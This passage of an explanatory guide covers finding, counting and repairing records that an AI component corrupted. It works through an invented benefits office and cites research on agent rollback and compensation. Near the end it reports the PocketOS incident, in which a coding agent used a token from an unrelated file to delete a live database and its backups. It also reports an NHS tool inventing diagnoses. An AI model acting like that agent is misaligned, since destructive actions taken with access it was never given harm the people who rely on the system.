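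Staff can often combine these. If the housing department's copy shows 1,150 for case 4417 on the night of day 2 and 600 on the night of day 3, the change happened in between, and the database log may show the minute it happened and the account that made it. But the housing department's 600 came from the same wrong record, so it isn't evidence of what the claimant earns. Staff need the letter or another independent source to establish that.

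If nobody can date the prompt change, the office should extend the incident window back to the last time it can prove the old prompt was in service. If that was five working days earlier, staff have another 5,000 records to consider. That is a lot of extra work, but choosing a later date for convenience could leave wrong incomes unexamined.

Staff should keep reconstructed entries in a separate file that names the source of each one. If staff add these entries to the original log, later reviewers cannot tell what the system recorded at the time from what somebody inferred afterwards. If nothing can substitute for a missing record, staff should enter "unknown".

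### Cost and privacy

Writing such detailed log entries takes little processing time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, mostly on simulated workloads, their full system typically took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, if each letter at the benefits office produced ten entries, a day's 1,000 letters would need about half a second of processing and 5 megabytes. Saved text, old prompts and scans take more room, though the office probably has to keep the letters anyway.

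Connecting an old case system to the log and maintaining the connection will usually cost much more than storing the log. The office can weigh this against the cost of searching for affected records without a log. If comparing one record with its letter costs £4, checking all 12,000 costs £48,000, and a good log saves £4,000 for every 1,000 records it rules out. A shorter log may be enough for a component that only drafts internal notes.

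Privacy is the harder problem. A detailed log is a second collection of incomes, letters and staff names, and people who cannot open the case records might be able to open the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. But a plain fingerprint of an income gives little protection, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all plausible incomes and look for a match. To prevent this, the office would have to mix a secret key into the calculation. It would also need to keep the earlier values in readable form somewhere, because nobody can restore 1,150 from a fingerprint.

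Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry under its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. This also eases the conflict between an append-only log and a duty to erase personal data, because the office can destroy the keys and leave the chain intact. It must also destroy any master key that could regenerate them. The researchers do not claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in every case.

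### Legal minimums

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require any system to keep a record's value before a change, so a log could probably comply and still be of limited use for recovery.

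Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it, according to Baig and Kazmi's summary in *Article 19*. Article 26(6), in the text published by the European Commission, places a similar duty on deployers and adds that the period must suit the system's intended purpose. If an office buys its component as a service, the supplier may hold the model and prompt logs, so the office's contract should guarantee access to them.

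Keeping logs for six months can be too short. Australia took more than two years to pause its unlawful benefit cancellations, and a six-month log would have covered less than a quarter of that period. But data protection law limits how long an office may keep personal data without a reason. One workable compromise is to delete logs on a schedule but suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an error.

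Like the AI Act's duties to stop, these duties are not yet in force. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the same start dates for the logging requirement, December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them, cites the late arrival of technical standards among the problems that made compliance harder than expected.

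Rules for medicines have long been more specific about changes to records. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails for electronic records that fall under the Food and Drug Administration. The trail must record the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure earlier information, and the organisation must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. A log that replaced 1,150 with 600 and kept no trace of the earlier value would break this rule.

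The clause dates from 1997, but Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, considers it one of the least well implemented. Many teams log who changed what and when but overlook the requirements to secure the trail and preserve earlier values. Annex 11, the EU's counterpart for medicine manufacturing, was due for revision in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to a schedule reported by GMP Publishing.

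### Emerging standards

Standards for AI logs are not yet final. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May.

Many engineering teams already use the open-source OpenTelemetry formats to collect traces, step-by-step records of a program's work. The database company Greptime (2026) reported that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI were still in development in May 2026, with no public date for a stable version. An earlier release had already renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search under the old name would miss newer entries. An office that uses these traces should therefore record the version of the convention with them.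 It should also check that its software keeps every trace, because monitoring systems often save only a sample. A sample may be enough to spot a slow server, but not to find every record that a faulty prompt changed.

Several proposals deal specifically with agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a hash-chained format with required fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for whole sessions, including the messages exchanged. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and neither is an adopted standard.

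## Finding the affected records and counting the uncertain ones

With the component stopped and the logs saved, the invented benefits office still has 12,000 case records that may hold a wrong income. Checking every record against its letter would cost £48,000, at £4 each, and payments would be based on doubtful figures until staff finished. It is cheaper to narrow the list first by time, then by component version, then by kind of letter. The last step is to trace each wrong income to whatever used it, which makes the list longer again.

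### The search, step by step

The incident window may start long before anyone notices a problem. In the failed agent runs Wang and colleagues examined, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. In 37 of 88 runs, the fault came before the step that human labellers picked as the decisive mistake. These runs were single tasks, not weeks of office work, but the findings are still a good reason not to start the window at the first complaint.

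The office can test whether the errors began on the logged date of the prompt change by sampling records from the days before it. If staff check 300 of the 5,000 records from the previous five working days and find no misread pay, they can be 95% confident that the error affects no more than about 1% of the 5,000, or 50 records. If they find several errors, the prompt change is not the whole explanation and the window has to start earlier. Staff should also look for anything the component wrote after the recorded stop, in case a task in progress finished late.

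Next, staff select every record that the component wrote with the suspect version, prompt 15. In the simplest case, these are the same 12,000 records. But if the office had sent only half the letters to the new prompt for the first four days, this step would remove 2,000 records. If an engineer had tried the prompt on live cases the week before, this step would add some records that a search by date would miss.

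The third step uses the condition that triggers the error, which here is a letter about fortnightly pay. Staff should check those letters first but keep the others on the list, because they may be wrong about what triggers the error. A component that records two weeks' pay as a month's might do the same with four weeks' pay. A claimant who earns 1,200 every four weeks earns 1,300 a month (1,200 × 13 ÷ 12). If the component recorded 1,200 as the monthly figure, it would be only about 8% too low, and few people would notice.

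Finally, staff follow the lineage, the recorded links from each suspect income to everything derived from it. In case 4417, where the component wrote 600 instead of 1,300, that could include:

- the entitlement calculation and the payments based on it
- the decision letter
- the housing department's copy
- any note in the component's own memory
- decisions that caseworkers made after reading the figure, such as a hardship supplement

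A record is not suspect merely because it was created after the error. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, apply this rule to AI agents with a saved memory. Their method starts from a memory already diagnosed as faulty and follows recorded dependencies, regardless of the order in which items were created. It then keeps any item that also has a source unaffected by the fault. A case summary that cites both the wrong income and a correct payslip might therefore be kept. The test is lenient because one good source is enough to keep the whole item, even if that source supports only part of it.

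In 150 test cases, the method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% for the best alternative, asking a language model to judge what needed repair. But when the agents used their repaired memories again, the failure recurred more often with the method (26.6% against 12.1%). A narrow search saves work but may leave more of the error behind. There is little other evidence. *Always-On Agents* (2026), an earlier survey of 435 works on agents' memory and stored state, found only 27 that offered any form of rollback and none that reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

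Copies in other systems are harder to trace because the office cannot search the housing department's logs. The office can send the department the case numbers, record versions and dates of every copy, then ask what it did with the copies and whether it passed them on.

### Replaying only the work that depended on the error

Once staff know that an income figure was wrong, they need to know which later results it changed. Selective re-execution finds these by rerunning only the steps that the bad input could have influenced. The technique comes from research on computer break-ins.

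*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a single computer after an intrusion. During ordinary use, Retro logs which programs read and changed which files, and keeps earlier copies of the files. After an intrusion, an administrator identifies the intruder's first action. Retro restores the files that this action changed, then reruns the legitimate programs that had used those files, without repeating the intruder's action. If a program's output changes, Retro also reruns whatever used that output.

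Retro avoids most of the repair work by checking whether a program's input has really changed. Suppose an intruder adds an account to the password file. Every later login reads that file, but Alice's login depends only on Alice's line, which hasn't changed, so Retro doesn't rerun it. In one test, where an attacker had changed a password, these checks reduced the number of running programs Retro had to repair from 430 to one. Retro can't undo an intrusion after someone has deleted the records of it, so its logs limit how far back it can go.

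Retro requires someone to find the original bad action, whereas Warp, a system for web applications, requires only the software fix. Chandra, Kim and colleagues' *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011) describes how an administrator supplies the corrected code and Warp reruns the past requests that used the faulty part. A request that gives the same result as before did not trigger the fault. If the result differs, Warp repairs the data and reruns whatever depended on it. In a test with 5,000 users, it reran 14 of 50,011 page visits. Warp can't limit the rerun in this way when a fault affects everything. In one such test, with 100 users, it reran all 1,005 page visits and took about nine times as long as the original processing.

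The benefits office can use this approach for its entitlement calculations, which are ordinary code, by replacing the income of 600 with 1,300 and recalculating. If a claimant's payment stays the same, perhaps because a cap applies at both incomes, nobody has to trace that payment further. The decision letter still needs correcting if it mentions an income of 600. Some steps cannot be rerun. When a user has edited a page that existed only because of an attack, Warp cannot determine what the user would otherwise have done, so it prompts the user to decide. A caseworker has to make the same kind of decision about the hardship supplement.

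Rerunning the AI component gives weaker evidence. Warp records the results of unpredictable functions and reuses them, so a rerun differs only because of the fix. The office can't do that with the component's answers, because those are what it wants to replace. Some letters will give a different income for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and others will give the same wrong income because the old prompt misreads them too. A rerun can therefore help staff decide which letters to read, but they shouldn't copy its answers straight into the case records.

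Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, apply selective re-execution to AI agents whose instructions change while they are working. Their software records what information each step reads. If a user changes the budget for a plan, the software stops or repeats the steps that read the budget and any that depended on them, and keeps the rest. In two test applications, this took 41% to 56% fewer calls to the model than starting again, and 31% to 44% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step. The final outputs matched those of a full restart in every test.

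REVISE reuses a result only if it can show that the result is still valid. In all 48 test cases without detailed dependency records, it repeated as much work as a full restart. It also holds back tool actions, such as a database write, until a final check. The benefits office is 12 days too late for that. It can still use the dependency tracking, but it has to repair what the component has already written.

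### Estimating how many records are wrong

The office also needs to estimate how many records are wrong. In the invented example, it gives every saved letter to a second AI model, which extracts the amount and frequency of pay. Ordinary code then calculates the monthly income and flags any record that shows a different figure. This detector flags 1,500 of the 12,000 records.

Some flags will be false alarms, and the detector will miss some errors, so staff read a random sample of the flagged letters and another of the unflagged ones.

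| Group | Records | Checked | Wrong in sample | Estimated wrong | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 1,200 | 1,107 to 1,280 |
| Not flagged | 10,500 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 105 | 22 to 303 |
| Total | 12,000 | 500 | 163 | 1,305 | |

The best estimate is that 1,305 records are wrong, or about 11%. Adding the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a cautious range of 1,129 to 1,583.

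The unflagged group contains far fewer errors, but its estimate has the wider range, so the office should do more sampling there. Staff have to read all 1,500 flagged letters anyway to correct those records, which will give an exact count for that group. If they check another 900 unflagged records, bringing the total to 1,200, and find 12 wrong in all, the range for the unflagged group narrows to about 54 to 183. The extra checks cost £3,600.

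Checking every unflagged record is harder to justify on cost. After the first sample, 10,200 remain, probably with about 102 errors among them. Checking them all would cost £40,800, or about £400 for each error found. The search would break even if each error cost the office £400, but would lose money if each cost £60. Harm to claimants can justify the search even if an error costs the office less than £400. A second detector may find many of the errors for less money.

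People miss errors too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently check 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them had missed a real defect. Each error that a reader misses in the benefits office's sample of 300 lowers the estimate by 35 records, so it is worth having two people read those letters. They should not know which records the detector flagged, in case they read the flagged ones more carefully.

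### Correcting the count with the detector's error rates

An office that already knows how often its detector is wrong can estimate the total without new samples. The method dates from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on screening tests for disease. It uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of wrong records that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of correct records that it leaves alone. If *w* is the true share of wrong records, the share that the detector flags is:

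flagged = sensitivity × *w* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *w*)

The first part is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *w* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*w* = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The detector flagged 12.5% of the records. With a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 97.2%, the corrected share of affected records is 0.097 ÷ 0.892, or 10.9%, which is again 1,305 records.

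This agreement does not confirm the estimate, because both rates come from the same two samples. The office calculated the sensitivity by dividing 1,200 by 1,305, and the specificity by dividing the 10,395 correct unflagged records by all 10,695 correct ones. The formula is useful when the rates come from somewhere else, such as the supplier's tests, but then the answer can be badly wrong.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Estimated wrong records |
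|---|---|---|
| 92% | 97.2% | 1,305 |
| 92% | 99% | 1,516 |
| 92% | 95% | 1,034 |
| 80% | 97.2% | 1,508 |
| 92% | 87% | −76 |

A negative answer at least shows that the rates don't fit. The figures of 1,034 and 1,516 look perfectly reasonable.

Borrowed rates may not apply because a detector's performance depends on whose errors it is checking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI models that graded other models' answers. Fiedler scored each grader as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction formula divides by this score, so a low score also magnifies any error in the rates. The benefits office's detector scores 0.892, so it magnifies such errors only slightly.

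Testing the detector on more old data would narrow the range but would not remove the assumption that the tested items resemble the new ones, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out about its own attempt at the correction. The office's samples avoid that assumption because they come from the incident itself.

The correction is also unreliable when errors are very rare. If only 12 of the 12,000 records were wrong, this detector would flag about 11 of them along with 336 correct ones, and a tiny error in the specificity would throw the corrected count far off. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and their pregnancies, dealt with this by applying the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out. The benefits office could likewise apply it only to letters that mention pay.

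The correction can't help if the detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the detector's sensitivity. In 100 test conversations with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, the automatic quality gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. An office whose monitoring shows no errors has therefore learned very little until someone reads a sample of the letters.

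### Two detectors, and the errors that both miss

A second detector offers another way to estimate the total. In *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), Klazar describes a rule that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If two proofreaders read the same text, one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, the text contains about *a* × *b* ÷ *c* errors. Researchers who estimate animal populations or unrecorded deaths call this capture–recapture.

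Suppose staff check every record that either detector flags, and confirm that the first detector found 1,200 wrong records and the second found 783, with 720 on both lists. The second detector therefore found 60% of the wrong records that the first did. If it also found 60% of all wrong records, the total is 1,305. Together the detectors found 1,263, so about 42 wrong records have not been found.

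The calculation works only if the detectors miss errors independently. For example, the second detector might be another AI model that reads the same letters and fails on the same vague phrases, such as "every other Friday". It might again find 783 wrong records, but with 765 of them already on the first list. The calculation would then give a total of 1,228, with only 10 still missing. If the true total is 1,305, the detectors have missed 87. Because both fail on the same letters, their lists overlap heavily and the search looks almost complete.

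AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even if different companies had built them. The models are now old and reading letters is a different task, but the pattern is a problem for any detector that compares two models' answers, because it can't flag an error that both make, such as reading 600 as monthly pay.

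Two detectors are not enough to test properly whether they are independent. For this reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends at least three sources. Closely related sources can also be treated as one. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two official lists of deaths that depended heavily on each other, then compared the combined list with church records. The benefits office could combine the results from its AI detectors and compare them with wages that employers report to the tax authority. Employers' reports also have gaps, but those have little to do with how a claimant words a letter.

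Capture–recapture can still serve as a warning. If its estimate of the number of errors is much higher than the estimate from the random samples, something is wrong with one of the two. If its estimate is lower, the office should trust the samples.

### A status for every record

The office needs a ledger that gives every record a status, with the date, the evidence and the name of whoever changed it, because a caseworker can't tell from an estimate of 1,305 whether to trust the record on the screen.

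| Status | Evidence needed | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The component could have affected the record, and nobody has checked it | Normal payments, with a visible warning; no automated cut or cancellation |
| Suspected | A detector flagged it, the claimant disputes it, or it derives from a record in doubt | No automated decisions; staff read the letter before relying on it |
| Confirmed wrong | A person found that it disagrees with the letter or another good source | No new decisions based on it; provisional payments only |
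| Cleared | A person found that it agrees with the source, or the lineage shows that the error could not have reached it | Normal use |
| Corrected | The case system has stored a new value | Staff may use it; automated decisions wait |
| Verified | Someone other than the corrector has compared the stored value with the source | Normal use |
| Undeterminable | The letter is missing or unclear, and no other source settles the matter | A provisional figure that a named person has approved, with a permanent label |

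A cleared record can also become suspected again. For example, if someone cleared a record by checking only for fortnightly pay, it becomes suspected again if engineers discover that the component misread four-weekly pay as well. The ledger should therefore include what the person checked.

After the first samples, the benefits office's ledger looks like this:

| Status | Records | Probably wrong |
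|---|---|---|
| Confirmed wrong | 163 | 163 |
| Cleared | 337 | 0 |
| Suspected | 1,300 | 1,040 |
| Unknown | 10,200 | 102 |

If a manager marks the 10,200 unknown records as cleared because the detector did not flag them and 99% are probably right, about 102 wrong incomes will be hidden among records that staff believe someone has checked. Nobody would then have a reason to look at them again. The same problem can arise without anyone marking the records as cleared. If the case system shows a warning only for suspected records, an empty status field looks as if the record has been cleared. The system should treat an empty field as unknown.

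But freezing every unknown record would stop payments to thousands of people whose records are correct. The office can keep using these records without treating them as checked. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* applies the same distinction to agents' memories. A memory that nobody has diagnosed as faulty stays in use, but the method does not count it as verified. Derived memories that contain a fact from a faulty memory go into quarantine, where auditors can read them but the agent can't.

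Data protection law may require tighter limits on some records. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The organisation may store the data, but can use it only with the person's consent or on a few other grounds, such as a legal claim or an important public interest. It must tell the person before it lifts the restriction. The person has to raise the matter, and most claimants won't know that their recorded income is wrong, so the office should limit the use of suspected records without waiting for complaints. It should also make sure that these limits don't stop a payment the claimant needs.

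### A false diagnosis in an NHS record

A record can stay wrong after someone has spotted the error, as happened in Britain's National Health Service. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (2025), Nolan reported that a London man in his mid-20s was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him.

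They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that processes incoming medical documents. The patient had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time. The summary described chest pain and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, in "Health City".

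An NHS representative said a member of staff had noticed the mistake and written a corrected version, but then got distracted and saved the original. In the ledger's terms, the record was "confirmed wrong" and never became "corrected", because the stored text had not changed. A status based on the staff member's memory of fixing it would have been false. The error probably led to the screening invitation, though Nolan presents this link only as a presumption.

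The representative called it a one-off case of human error and stressed that a person reviews every document. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports similar concerns about a different kind of tool, one that writes up consultations.

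Finding out whether the error was a one-off requires checking the practice's other records. Searching for the invented address is an easy first step, since no genuine letter comes from Health City. But if that search found nothing, the other summaries could still be wrong, because the AI could have invented a diagnosis without inventing an address.

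## Restoring, reversing or correcting the records

Suppose staff at the invented benefits office have read all 1,500 flagged letters and found 1,200 wrong incomes, as the samples predicted. The ledger now lists 1,203 records as confirmed wrong, including the three from the unflagged sample. There are probably about 100 more among the records nobody has checked, but the office can start repairs without waiting to find them.

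A team can repair the damage from an AI-caused error by rollback (usually from a backup), compensation or forward correction. Forward correction adds the right value as a new entry and keeps the wrong one in the history.

### One record under each method

In case 4417, the component replaced an income of £1,150 with £600 on day 3, but the correct figure was £1,300. Suppose the office reduces its payment by 30p for every pound of monthly income. Understating income by £700 then produces an overpayment of £210 a month.

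If the office rolls the record back, the income returns to 1,150. That figure was right until the claimant changed jobs, but it is now 150 too low, so the office would still overpay by £45 a month. The rollback would also erase anything a caseworker had added to the record since day 3. A forward correction enters 1,300 from day 1 and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Neither method recovers the £210 the office has already paid. Recovering it requires compensation.

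Rolling back the whole database would be much worse. The office would lose the staff edits to 3,100 records and about 10,700 correct incomes along with the wrong ones. At £4 a record, processing the 12,000 letters again by hand would cost £48,000, and redoing the edits would cost £12,400, if staff could still find out what they had changed. Correcting 1,203 records at the same rate costs £4,812, or about £12,000 including the £7,200 the office spent reading 1,800 letters to find them.

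Rollback makes more sense if someone notices the error early. After an hour, the component would have written about 125 records and staff would have edited about 32, so it might be quicker to roll back and redo all the work than to sort the correct records from the wrong ones. Rollback is also the obvious choice if the database is gone or unreadable.

The old backup is useful even if the office never puts it into service. According to *Point in time recovery*, a guide from the database hosting company Railway, restoring to a chosen moment creates a new service and leaves the original in place. The benefits office could likewise open an old copy beside the live database, look up what each record held before the prompt change, and check any value before copying it across.

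Restoring from a backup works only if the backup predates the error. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. An office that had only daily backups and took twelve working days to notice the error would have lost every backup from before it.

Forward correction has drawbacks too. Someone has to establish the right value for every record, which a rollback doesn't require. The wrong value also stays in the history, where a badly written report may still pick it up. For example, a program that averages all the incomes ever entered for case 4417 will include the incorrect 600.

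### Choosing a method

How far an action can be reversed is a matter of degree. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, sort an AI agent's possible actions into five classes:

- actions with an exact inverse
- actions with an inverse that works only under a stated condition, such as a time limit
- actions that a later one can offset at a loss, such as a cancellation fee
- actions that use something up for good
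- actions with effects outside the system

Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and the last two classes score zero. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring action. In case 4417, the office can reverse the change to the income field exactly and can offset the payment at some cost. It can't unsend the decision letter, so the whole sequence scores zero even if the office fully repairs the database.

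POLAR uses these scores to block risky actions before an agent takes them. With this blocking, the agents' average task score rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and the stronger models often did worse. Kang and colleagues also note that a high score means only that there appears to be a way to undo the action, not that it will work. The classes are still a good starting point for a recovery team, together with the number of records and the amount of valid work done since.

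| Can the office reverse it? | Valid later edits | Records | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from a backup | Few or none | Most of the database | Rollback, then redo the few edits |
| Only in part, because the data is gone and the backup is old | Lost with the data | Most of the database | Rollback, then rebuild the gap from outside records |
| Yes, field by field | None in the affected records | Many | Forward correction by script |
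| Yes, field by field | Some in the affected records | Any number | Forward correction, with a person deciding each conflict |
| No, but a new action can offset it | Any | Any number | Compensation |
| No, and nothing offsets it | Any | Any number | Correct the source, tell those affected, and record the effect as permanent |

The benefits office has to combine several of these methods. If staff edits are spread evenly, about 311 of the 1,203 wrong records have been edited since the component wrote to them, and 892 have not.

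| Damage | Method |
|---|---|
| 892 wrong incomes in records with no later edits | Forward correction by script, using the figures that staff took from the letters |
| 311 wrong incomes in records with later edits | Forward correction by a caseworker, who decides which edits to keep |
| Payments still waiting to go out | Cancel and recalculate |
| Payments already in claimants' accounts | Compensation |
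| Decision letters already delivered | A corrected letter |
| The component's own saved notes about incomes | Rollback or deletion, after saving a copy as evidence |

Many of the 311 will take a caseworker only seconds, because the later edit was a new address or phone number. Records where someone granted a hardship supplement because the income looked like 600 will take longer.

The office may be able to stop a payment that is still in its own queue. Once the money is in the claimant's account, the office can only record an overpayment of £210 and then recover it in instalments, deduct it from later payments or write it off, depending on what the law allows. The original payment stays in the history in every case. A write-off is also a form of compensation, and someone needs to approve and record it so that the accounts don't show a debt nobody intends to collect.

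### Undoing a job step by step

Database researchers worked out the logic of compensation in the 1980s for long-running jobs. A database normally treats a job as one transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none does. While the job runs, it can hold on to the data it uses, making other jobs wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes and has its own compensating transaction. The database system guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

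The benefits office's handling of a letter could be a saga with four steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the new income | Enter the earlier income again |
| 2 | Recalculate the entitlement | Recalculate from the earlier income |
| 3 | Order the payment | Cancel it, or record an overpayment |
| 4 | Post the decision letter | Post a letter withdrawing it |

If step 4 fails because the printing service rejects the letter, the system compensates for step 3, then step 2, then step 1. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it reversed the entitlement first, the payment could still go out for an entitlement that no longer existed.

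A compensation should undo only the step it corrects, because the record may have changed since. Suppose a claimant owed the office £100 from an old loan when the office overpaid them by £210, and they have since repaid £40 of the loan. To compensate, the office should add £210 to the current balance of £60, making £270. If it added £210 to the old balance of £100 instead, the record would show a debt of £310 and omit the repayment. Restoring a backup loses later changes in the same way, but across the whole database.

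Other people can also see the result of each step before the saga ends. If the housing department copies the income between steps 1 and 4, the saga's compensations won't change that copy unless somebody has added a compensation for it.

Compensations can also fail. The bank may refuse to cancel a payment, or the case system may refuse to record an overpayment because the case has closed. Retrying may help if the fault is temporary, provided the request can't take effect twice. Garcia-Molina and Salem also suggested keeping an alternative piece of code for the same compensation, or having a person repair the failed one so that the sequence can continue. In the benefits office, the alternative to cancelling a payment is to record an overpayment. If that fails too, the case should go to a named caseworker and stay open in the ledger until someone has settled it.

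The benefits office should first hold any letters and payments that have not gone out, and then correct each case forwards from the income. Staff need the income to calculate the entitlement, and the entitlement to work out the overpayment and write the letter. The office cannot simply run its sagas backwards, because they all finished days ago and doing so would return cases to the beginning without producing the correct results it wants.

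### Recovery tools for AI agents

An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer cannot write out the sequence of compensations in advance. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) address this with software that sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log. It records each tool call as pending before the call runs, then as completed or failed.

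When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary. If that doesn't work, RAC uses a language model to find another tool for the same purpose. If that fails too, RAC reverses all the agent's completed calls, latest first. It then updates the agent's context, the text that the model works from, with a summary of what happened. To reverse a call, RAC needs the matching tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and the input for that tool, such as the booking reference. Developers can supply these pairs; otherwise, RAC uses a language model to work them out.

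In simulated telecom support, an agent with RAC succeeded in 99% of runs, against 45% for the same kind of agent without it. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set up to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The agent with RAC did this in two of three runs using Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three using GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination caused the GPT-5.4 failures. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the failures show that a log of every call doesn't guarantee a clean reversal. A language model chose the pairs in most of these tests, and pairs written by developers might work better.

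RAC assumes that tools with no known reversal had no side effects, which is risky. Perera and colleagues chose this assumption for a practical reason: printing a line of text has no opposite, and an agent that raised an error at every such step would be useless. But in the benefits office, neither "read letter" nor "post decision letter" has a reversal, and although reading a letter changes nothing, a claimant may sign a lease because of a letter that was posted. RAC would skip both steps and could report a complete rollback while the wrong letter was in the post.

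A safer rule is to have developers label every tool as read-only, reversible, open to compensation or irreversible, and to treat any unlabelled tool as irreversible. A rollback report should list the irreversible calls for a person to follow up. Perera and colleagues mention letting the user decide, or using a model to determine whether a tool has side effects, but leave both for future work.

RAC's published procedure also stops at the first reversal that fails and reports the error. If it can't cancel a payment, it leaves the entitlement and income behind that payment unreversed, and someone has to finish the reversal by hand. RAC also reacts only to errors it can detect. When the component wrote 600 to case 4417, the call completed normally, so RAC would not have started a reversal. A reversal run 12 days later would put back 1,150.

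*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repeatedly saves an agent's context together with the files in its workspace as the agent works. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the software restores both the context and the files to that point. The agent also keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed.

On 82 long engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with AgentRewind and 62.2% without it. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the context, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewind at all. When they restored only the files, it was 65.9%. An office that corrects its database but not the component's memory, or the reverse, risks a similar mismatch.

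In one of these tasks, the agent had to repair a software library and then list a set of files, including six deliberately damaged test files that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the listing tool with a wrong setting, and the tool overwrote all six with valid files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents did not match the originals. Starting again from the beginning restored the originals each time but lost the finished repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the mistake, kept both the repairs and the original files, and completed the task.

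The benefits office has no such convenient restore point, because correct letters, wrong readings and staff edits were mixed together over 12 days. Returning an agent to an earlier state can also bring back the original fault.

Neither tool can undo what has happened outside its reach. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. RAC can call another service to request a refund, if a tool for that exists, but it can't make the recipient return the money. Neither tool can take back a letter that a claimant has read, remove a figure from another organisation's system, or reverse a decision that a person made because of it.

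### PocketOS and the backup that seemed to be gone

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database to an AI agent on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. It did this with a single command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database stored on the volume, along with its backups.

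PocketOS restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. Its customers could work again, but all bookings and sign-ups from those three months were missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still charging some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

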